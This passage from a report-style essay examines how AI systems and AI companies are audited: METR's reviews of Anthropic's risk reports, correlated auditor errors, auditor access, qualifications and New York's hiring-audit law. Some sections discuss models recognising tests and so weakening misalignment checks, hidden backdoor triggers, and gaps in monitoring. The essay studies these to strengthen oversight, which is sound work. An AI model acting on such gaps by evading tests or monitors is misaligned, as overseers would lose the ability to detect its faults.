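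METR has been unusually open about the effect of that dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. METR let companies leave silently and challenged relatively few of the cuts they requested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant to its main assessment. Each omission may have been reasonable, but a reader cannot tell whether METR would have applied the same test to a flattering claim. An evaluator funded by donors evidently still depends on companies' goodwill.

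METR kept control of publication. It sent the companies a draft a week in advance without asking for their approval, and afterwards made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

### Audits carried out with AI

An auditor with none of these ties can still miss the same faults as the developer, particularly if both rely on the same AI model. Audit teams have begun to use AI agents to check every record instead of a sample. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of such audits from 0 to 3 in three respects.

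| | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the AI provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
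| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No component that learned from data | Records from protected hardware, which the provider cannot fabricate |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get a 0 if it used the auditee's model to read the auditee's account of events. If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

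The case for the middle column rests on a formula. Suppose the auditee misses a fault with probability *p*, the auditor misses it with probability *q*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then:

Pr(both miss) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The term *pq* is the probability that the auditee and the auditor would both miss the fault if their errors were unrelated, and the second term adds the effect of shared blind spots. If each misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% when the correlation ρ is 0 and 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) when it is 0.5. Out of 1,000 faults, the auditee misses 100. An auditor whose errors are unrelated to the auditee's would catch 90 of those, while one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch 45.

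Correlation between auditors limits how much adding more of them helps. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, *n* auditors provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, this number never exceeds two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated generated text, so the correlation between auditors could be different.

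The correlation between pairs also doesn't show how many faults a large panel would miss. Every model may miss some faults, such as a hidden instruction that deceives a whole model family, and adding more models of that family would not help. Alternatively, faults may vary in difficulty, and a larger panel would eventually catch most of them. With the correlation from the experiment and an individual miss rate of 10%, about 4.6% of faults would get past all nine reviewers on a panel under the first explanation, but only 0.9% under the second. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

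Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled several kinds of audit of a purchasing agent. An outside firm that used the auditee's model family caught and reported 8.9% of the faults the agent had missed, in the category where the firm did worst. An internal team with different AI and protected records caught and reported 51.6%. These figures come from assumed values, not measurements. For example, they assumed that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds and an internal team 60%. If different AI is assumed to help less, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%. The comparison does show that hiring an outside auditor may achieve little if the auditor tends to miss the same faults as the agent.

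Using human auditors does not entirely remove the correlation between the auditor's errors and the AI's. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an older experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. A human auditor may likewise struggle with the cases that the AI found difficult. Ghanem and Al-Bander still require a named person to sign the opinion, with the authority to withhold it.

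A high grade for evidence can also mislead, because it shows only how hard the records are to falsify. The lender in the earlier example could have received a 3 for evidence by keeping a perfectly protected log of the 40,000 applications that its model scored, even if the log omitted the 2,000 that the identity check rejected. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state which cases it covers, what it leaves out and why.

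## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor's access limits which claims an audit can support. For example, an auditor who could only send test applications to the lender's scoring model would never have found the 2,000 people whom the identity check turned away. In most audits, the auditee decides how much access to give. Some auditors can only query a finished model, while a few can read the minutes of the meeting that approved its release.

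### Five kinds of access

An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, can send a system requests and read its answers. If a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon, a single usable set of instructions from the chatbot would prove the claim false. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system. Query access also works for any type of model and exposes the company to fewer risks than stronger access would.

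An auditor cannot prove that a model is safe by querying it. A disgruntled engineer might have trained the model to drop its safeguards whenever a request contains a secret sequence of three words from a list of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so an auditor who tries a million of them has one chance in a million of finding the right one. The auditor also cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the requested knowledge or has it but does not output it.

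*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also holds that query results are certain to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is no longer true for models that can recognise a test. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such recognition might have weakened the company's tests for misalignment (behaviour or goals that the developers did not intend). METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

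*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for letting auditors go beyond querying a model and examine its internals, above all its weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. With them, an auditor can calculate how small changes to a request would alter the chance of a dangerous answer, and so search systematically for an attack. The auditor can also train the model a little further to stop it refusing requests, which may reveal knowledge that the refusals had hidden.

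Researchers cannot yet read a model's internal activity reliably, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception there has only weak evidence of honesty. An auditor who tests attacks that require the weights may also overstate the danger from ordinary users, who do not have them, although such attacks matter a great deal if a thief copies the model. Auditors also cannot learn from the weights what the developer knew or did.

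An auditor needs training data and technical records to check whether the developer really removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, or whether it ran ten safety tests and published only the best six. These materials are part of what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. The auditor can also use notes on an attack that worked last year to see where to try again.

For example, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR a confidential supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the supplement included an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey about using the models. Survey results are hard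 to interpret without the questions. But an auditor who reads such records still cannot easily tell whether any are missing.

In interviews, staff can often explain what is missing from the documents, such as which tests they had no time for and who objected to the launch. They may also misremember, protect a colleague or fear for their jobs. An auditor can reduce these problems by choosing the interviewees, questioning two people separately about the same decision, and then asking to see the messages they mention.

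Auditors who can read a company's minutes, messages and approvals can learn what executives knew and when. They might find that the chief executive saw two days before launch that the chatbot had failed a weapons test, and released it anyway. That finding wouldn't settle whether the launch was safe, and executives who expect an audit may discuss awkward results by phone, which leaves no written record. Inside access also lets auditors examine uses of AI that customers never see. For its pilot report of early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, which an outsider could not have done by querying their public products.

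### Auditing the whole company

Casper and colleagues focus mostly on what auditors need to examine a system. Brundage and colleagues extend the argument to the company that builds it. They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

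The definition covers developers of general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the state of the art. It excludes most models whose weights anyone can download and all companies that only build on somebody else's model, so it would not cover the CV vendor that rents a language model. But Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

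At a frontier developer, the auditor would examine digital systems, computing hardware and governance. The audit would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because an auditor who tests only one component can draw a false conclusion about the whole. For example, a public chatbot might refuse every dangerous request while staff use an unfiltered version on a badly protected internal network. Developers may also keep their riskiest systems for internal use or for selected customers, so tests of public products are likely to reveal less over time.

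Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to tell readers how much an audit took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for frontier AI generally; equals the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
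| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible; early trials by leading companies |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible; trials to follow those of AAL-3 |

Unlike the accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, the levels treat deception as a separate problem from error. A careful auditor at AAL-1 could find a mistake in the developer's test results but might miss results the developer had fabricated.

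Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels lack the technology and the organisations to carry them out. Deception is hard to exclude because an auditor has to establish that nothing is missing from the records, as the case of the lender's missing applications suggests. Suppose an auditor wants to rule out a secret training run at a company with 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's logs account for 65 million, the other 7 million could be idle time, broken chips or an undisclosed model. To tell which, the auditor would need hardware records that the company could not alter. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and the companies to fund research into methods for these levels.

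The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. The paper concedes that audits always cost something, so a voluntary scheme could put responsible developers at a disadvantage against those that refuse.

Critics have focused on who gets deep access and on what terms. Amodei compared evaluators such as METR, working inside Anthropic, to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff for the task, has authority over Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows, and is too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them; an accountant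 with comparable ties might have to decline the audit.

The objection about authority also applies to the AALs. A developer could accept an AAL-2 audit one year and, after a bad result, allow only an AAL-1 audit the next, unless a law requires it to open its records, as the Illinois law will.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that catastrophe from misaligned models is unlikely. It holds that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring internal use would probably limit much of the remaining danger. METR read the internal version of the report, while the public could read a redacted one.

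Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked from the internal report alone. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback and did not change its conclusions.

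METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. METR also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

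The confidential passages made METR more critical, because they contained examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted an important safeguard too much. METR itself had only the report, so it could learn about the failures that Anthropic had chosen to describe but could not search the monitoring logs for others.

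METR soon gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

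METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

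METR had seen little when it wrote the October review, but readers could therefore see everything it had written. In November METR saw far more, and readers had to take most of it on trust, which matters because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, a figure that outsiders cannot check.

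The same confidential material did show that one public sentence was misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible but more reassuring than the evidence. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's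 early warning threshold.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Both concerns are reasonable, since a description of exactly how a chatbot's weapons filter fails would help someone get past it, and a rival could copy a training method from an audit report. But a company can also use either reason to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders who have not seen the material cannot tell whether it has done so.

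Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer networks. They suggest similar arrangements for AI. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and tell the rest of the team only their conclusions. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

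Auditors can also examine a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for this. An auditor might work in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection, or send code to a server that runs it on the weights and returns only the results. Either arrangement greatly reduces the risk of theft, but the company may be able to watch what the auditor tries, and could later train the model to pass those tests. The auditor can keep some tests back until the last day, or run them on a machine that the company cannot monitor.

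Audits also raise privacy problems, because the records usually describe third parties. To compute an impact ratio for the CV-screening tool, an auditor needs to know each applicant's sex and result, but not their name. The vendor's server could run the auditor's code on the original records and release only totals. It might withhold totals for groups of fewer than ten so that nobody could work out an individual's result. But the auditor then couldn't check how the tool treated, say, the six disabled women who applied for one type of job. Some auditors should therefore be allowed to use the secure room to inspect results for small groups, even if they can't publish them.

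Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system could summarise or analyse information for the auditor when it is too sensitive to show to outsiders. The auditor would then have to check that the summary left out nothing important, which is hard without the original. If the system is the developer's own model, it may also have the same blind spots as the systems under audit.

A company can also grant access in stages. The auditor begins with queries and documents, and gets the weights or internal messages only if the early findings justify it. This exposes fewer of the company's secrets and suits a small vendor that cannot afford a full investigation. But a fault that does not show at the first stage will not prompt the deeper access that might reveal it. Letting the auditor open a random sample of the deeper records from the start partly solves this problem.

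More access does not help an auditor who cannot interpret what they find. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Tests by embedded evaluators are especially difficult to repeat because another group would need the same workspace, tools and permission.

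### Auditors without a contract

Journalists and academics who audit a company without its agreement can use only queries and published material, and even sending the queries may break the company's rules. Terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts, automated requests and bulk copying of pages. A sock puppet audit of a job site, which uses invented applicants, requires fake accounts and often automated requests and bulk copying too. The company can close the researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

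In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, Christo Wilson and two colleagues challenged it in court because they wanted to use fake profiles to test online platforms for discrimination. A federal judge decided in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The following year the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database. These decisions made prosecution much less likely, but companies could still close researchers' accounts and sue over breaches of their terms.

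A platform can hinder an outside audit by disabling the auditors' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021. Researchers at New York University had recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which political advertisements they saw. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to other Facebook data. The company said it had to do this to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest.

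Chatbots make the problem worse, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks exactly like someone who wants to make one, and an automated filter may ban both. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer two kinds of safe harbour, or protection for people who follow agreed rules. The legal one would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts for it, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by giving them an independent route of appeal.

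A company's promise binds only that company, so a prosecutor, or a user whose data the researcher has collected, could still take legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore address their recommendation to policymakers as well as developers. They want targeted safe harbours for safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practices, and they warn against creating a liability gap. If the protection covered every consequence of an audit, a researcher who published a working attack on a chatbot before the developer could fix it, or who leaked users' conversations, would not be liable to the people harmed.

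The protection a safe harbour gives depends largely on who decides whether an auditor acted in good faith. If the company decides, it can protect friendly academics and refuse a hostile newspaper. An independent body could instead register a study's methods confidentially in advance, so that the company does not learn what to hide. Journalists may still object to disclosing an investigation to an outside body before it starts. A safe harbour also removes only the penalty for sending queries. A journalist protected by one could show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but would still need a leak, a court order or the company's cooperation to find out whether anyone at the company had known.

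## Who is qualified to audit algorithms

In most places anyone can sell an algorithm audit, because the law does not require a particular qualification. A retail chain that wants its CV-screening tool checked may get offers from an accounting firm, a security company, a university group and a start-up. Their staff trained in different subjects, and the chain probably can't tell from the proposals which of them would notice a serious fault.

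### What a team has to know

The audit of the lender's credit-scoring system drew on several kinds of knowledge. Someone trained in audit method would check management's count of applications against the logs. A statistician would work out how many decisions to test. A specialist in consumer lending would ask what happens to applications before the model scores them, and a lawyer would ask whether an identity check that rejects mostly women is indirect discrimination. A social scientist might be the first to see why the check does so, since in many countries women change their surname when they marry far more often than men do.

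For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They thought it unlikely that one person would have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. But when asked what the work consists of, they described so many different methods that Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that defined it.

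Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the British government found that auditors need sector knowledge and the ability to judge a system's wider effects on society. People who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, it found, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, describes the technical skill that auditors need as "interrogation capability without operational ownership", which means they must be able to challenge the people who built a model but need not be able to run it.

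Five professions have a plausible claim to the work, and each developed around a different object of study.

| Profession | Strongest claim | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Rules for evidence, independence and signed opinions | Machine learning, and harm that does not appear in accounts |
| Information-systems auditors | Tracing data through a system and testing its logs and access controls | Judging whether a model's results are statistically sound or fair |
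| Security testers | Finding a way to make a system fail, and proving it | Faults that need no attacker, such as bias |
| AI evaluators | Measuring what advanced models can do | Company records and formal opinions |
| Social scientists | Experiments that detect discrimination, and knowledge of the people affected | Model internals and company controls |

Accountants are well qualified to lead an audit but less qualified to do the testing. Information-systems auditors are closer to the technology, but their association, ISACA, says in *Why IT auditors need AAIA* that understanding of AI is not widespread among them. ISACA sells a qualification to remedy this. CIPFA, the British institute for public-sector accountants, says in *Building trust in AI* that internal audit teams still have to build skills such as detecting bias and interpreting models.

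People who validate models in banks may come closest to combining the skills. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had worked with data scientists from finance and found that their methods carried over well to other uses of AI. But another interviewee said, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." A credit-model validator, for example, may know little about how landlords discriminate, which a team would need to know to design a fairness test for housing software.

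### Certifying the person

One way to vouch for competence is to examine the individual auditor. ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025 for people who are already auditors. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, applicants must hold an active qualifying credential, have passed the exam within the last five years and pay a US$50 application fee. At first, three credentials qualified: ISACA's own for information-systems auditors (CISA), the Institute of Internal Auditors' (CIA) and the American accountants' (CPA). ISACA has since extended the list, for example to members of the accountancy body ACCA (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*).

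The Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) exam has 90 questions and lasts two and a half hours, and the passing score is 450 on a scale that goes up to 800, according to Training Camp's *The Advanced in AI Audit Certification Explained* (2026). O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, notes that holders renew every three years through continuing education, without resitting the exam. In a brochure, ISACA also sets a loose requirement of "some technical experience with AI systems". An accountant with a little of that experience can therefore qualify, while a computer scientist who has published several audits cannot unless they also hold one of the listed credentials.

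ForHumanity, an American non-profit, bases its auditor qualification on audit criteria instead of an existing profession. Its volunteers write criteria for particular laws and uses, and it trains and examines people in applying them. A ForHumanity Certified Auditor therefore qualifies for a named scheme, not for AI auditing in general. This resembles the modular "tracks" that Groves and colleagues recommend, under which auditors of hiring tools and of medical software would meet the same core requirements and then specialise. The weakness is that ForHumanity both writes the criteria and examines the auditors, so an auditor could pass by applying poor criteria perfectly.

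The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a community of practice in which auditors promote common standards and try to organise the profession. Membership shows that a person takes part in that effort, but not that they have passed an exam.

A buyer also needs some reason to trust whoever issues a certificate. In August 2026 the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) says it was the first certifier of persons to receive this accreditation from UKAS. UKAS checked PECB's work against the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. A revised edition had come out that March, and certifiers have 36 months to make the transition, according to IAS (2026), an American accreditation body.

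Even a well-run exam tests mainly what candidates know. It can show that someone can define an impact ratio, but not that they would have looked for the lender's 2,000 missing applications.

### Accrediting the firm

The other way is to check the organisation that employs the auditors. For certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a chain of bodies does this, each checking the next.

| Who checks | Whom or what | Against | What the check covers |
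|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body, such as UKAS | Certifier, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Competence, impartiality, procedures and some live audits |
| Certifier | Company that builds or uses AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, roles, risk assessments and records |
| Company | Its own AI system | Its own policies and risk limits | Performance, bias and other risks |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of all kinds of management systems. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, as a supplement with extra requirements for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces much of ISO/IEC 42006 in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each clause, the certifier names the internal document that meets it, and NABCB's assessors mark the clause yes or no.

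Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university level
- four or more years in a full-time IT or data protection job, and a year or more of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, in the last five years

Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but team members can divide the more specialised subjects, such as data science, bias and impact assessment, among themselves. This is consistent with the interviewees' point that nobody knows everything. People who review the audit reports must meet the same requirements as the auditors. The person who takes the final decision may know less, as long as somebody else did the review.

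A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, under an experienced auditor who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few such auditors can have existed when the rule appeared, so until 2027 three information security audits count instead. A leader who qualifies this way may have spent most of their career in information security.

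The standard also restricts the certifier as a business. The certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI, data protection or risk management, carry out their internal audits, or outsource the certification audit. It must hold insurance or an equivalent. If a client refuses to show source code or other confidential material, the certifier must decide whether it can still audit adequately, and may not proceed if it can't. A binding annex governs how long an audit must take, which limits how far certifiers can compete on price by shortening audits.

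Accreditation bodies also watch auditors at work, because checking documents would not show whether they audit well. During its pilot, UKAS observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to be accredited. Its rivals LRQA and ISOQAR have followed. BSI already held accreditation from UKAS and its Dutch counterpart when it gained accreditation from the American body ANAB in March 2026.

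The accreditation chain can establish that a certifier is competent, but it requires only the company to measure the AI system itself. IAF (2025), then the global association of accreditation bodies, concluded from a Canadian pilot that certifiers in higher-risk fields should pair ISO/IEC 42001 with sector schemes because the standard is deliberately general. These schemes would add testable criteria and rules for sampling, as food safety programmes do.

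The company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body. An accreditation body depends less on any one client than most auditors do, but it still has an incentive to keep certifiers from moving to a more lenient body abroad.

### The field scan of 2022

Almost none of these arrangements existed when Costanza-Chock and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of the field. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, they identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits, interviewed ten leading figures and collected 152 survey responses. Most responses came from the United States, Britain and the European Union, with one each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America. The survey focused on professional auditors and did not systematically seek out community groups.

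Respondents agreed on broad principles and split over how to apply them.

| Question | Agreement | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law require audits? | 95% yes | 53% only for high-stakes systems, 42% for all |
| Should auditees have to disclose results? | 82% yes | 42% in full, 39% key figures only |
| Who is responsible for bias in bought-in tools or data? | 86% both vendor and client | |
| Should one body oversee audits? | 73% prefer separate bodies for each industry | |
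| Should the law define an audit? | | 47% yes, 53% prefer standards and guidelines |

Nearly two thirds of the respondents had never taken part in an audit, so the figures reflect the views of people around the field more than those of practitioners. Of all respondents, 74% rejected the idea that a bias audit should focus on outcomes and need not consider the code, but only 33% of first-party and 38% of third-party auditors did. Both groups of auditors were small. If a bias audit need not consider the code, a social scientist with good data may be able to do one without a programmer.

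Formal accreditation of auditors was among the three least popular of 13 regulatory options, and 75 respondents ranked it last. Respondents who ranked it low did not necessarily oppose it, since they may have wanted compulsory audits first. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended formal evaluation of auditors and, possibly, accreditation. They found that only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and tools, and that many worried about the rigour of their peers. Of the 43 auditors they asked for documentation of their work, four supplied a link to audit results.

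Since then, more ways to vouch for auditors have appeared. ISO has published standards for AI management systems and for the bodies that certify them, individuals can take accredited exams, and New York and the European Union have made some audits compulsory. But disagreement about what an audit is has persisted. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed three years later insisted on a precise meaning, while others used the word as convenient shorthand for selling their services.

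### The British roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people. It reports that buyers cannot easily tell how good these services are and that firms struggle to find qualified staff. Many firms train auditors themselves because outside courses cost too much or have little practical use.

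The government considered three remedies. It could help build a profession, with certificates or a register for individuals. It could certify particular audit processes, such as a bias test. Or it could rely on accreditation of firms.

It preferred to start by establishing auditing as a profession. Qualified staff would let firms show their competence, and a recognised career path would attract recruits. Certifying processes looked slow and expensive. A similar scheme in cybersecurity took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Auditors also combine processes differently for each client, and a certificate might imply that experts agree on a method when they do not. Accrediting firms looked difficult because their services were too varied for general requirements and there were too few standards to check them against.

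The objection about false consensus also applies to certifying people, because an exam has to treat some methods as correct. The government partly accepted this. It thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature, and asked for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. It suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify, since it is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

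Progress has been slow. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced the consortium that would do this work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for information technology, leads it, and the other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its initial one-year term, including the code, the skills framework, requirements on auditors' access to information and a registration process.

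In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the department that had written the roadmap. According to the Institute for Government, responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In September, *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reported that work on the code and the skills framework was under way, but that the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to open for applications in spring 2026 but apparently had not yet opened.

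Accreditation has moved quickly, although the government had expected it to have a limited effect in the near term. UKAS accredited its first certifier of AI management systems two months after the roadmap, and its first certifier of people who audit those systems within a year. It could do so because international standards already existed, but these cover only management systems. A British buyer still has no comparable way to check who is competent to test a hiring model for bias.

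### Whether auditors should need a licence

Certificates and accreditation are mostly voluntary. A licensing requirement would bar unqualified people from auditing algorithms. BCS wants the government to require professional registration for AI practitioners in general, ideally at chartered level.

The case for licensing auditors is that competition does little to protect the people harmed by a bad audit. A rejected job applicant, for example, did not choose the auditor, never sees the working papers and cannot take their business elsewhere. A licensing body could also strike off an auditor who signed a careless opinion. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the audit firm ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues she feared that some people in the field are technically competent but naive, and that a company could deceive them with a narrow audit. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that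 up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm. BSI also warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers when promoting its own accreditation, although it profits if buyers take the warning seriously.

Opponents of licensing answer that nobody yet knows enough to write the exam. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, two common ways of calculating uncertainty led to very different numbers of right and wrong conclusions from the same data. An exam that prescribed one of them would discourage auditors from trying a better method later. O'Neil herself worried that the law would define an audit too narrowly, which suggests that a person can want better auditors and still distrust early rules.

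Licensing could also exclude the people who have found some of the most important faults. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to name the best auditors. Those named more than once included O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Christo Wilson, all of whom had published at least one audit. ISACA's list of qualifying credentials does not include published audits. Community groups and journalists would find it even harder to get a licence, since they seldom have the money for courses or an employer who can supply supervised audits, even if they know from experience how a welfare algorithm treats claimants.

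Much of this conflict disappears if the licence covers only audit opinions required by law. A licensed auditor would sign the compulsory report on the CV-screening tool, and anyone could still send the tool invented applications and publish the results. The licensing body could begin with rules about conduct, such as independence, record-keeping and disclosure of methods, because these are more settled than the methods themselves. A public register like California's is a lighter option. Buyers can use it to see who the auditors are, and the public has somewhere to complain.

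A narrow licence would protect the public less than its supporters hope. An honest auditor with excellent records can still choose the wrong test, and a competent one still faces pressure to please the client. In Gujarat, auditors from the same profession reported far more truthfully when researchers changed how they were assigned, paid and checked. Companies could also use a narrow licence to dismiss findings from everyone else, for example by replying to a journalist that no licensed auditor had confirmed them. Regulators could limit this by accepting evidence from unlicensed investigators and requiring the licensed auditor to address it in the report.

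## New York City's bias audits and what they showed

New York City was the first place to require private employers to commission independent audits of their hiring algorithms. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and left the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to write the detailed rules and enforce them. The department held two public hearings and revised its draft rules before it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported.

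Researchers have since interviewed the auditors and searched for and analysed the audits, and New York State has audited the department. They found many weak audits, but some of the worst problems arose before an audit began or after it ended.

### What the law requires

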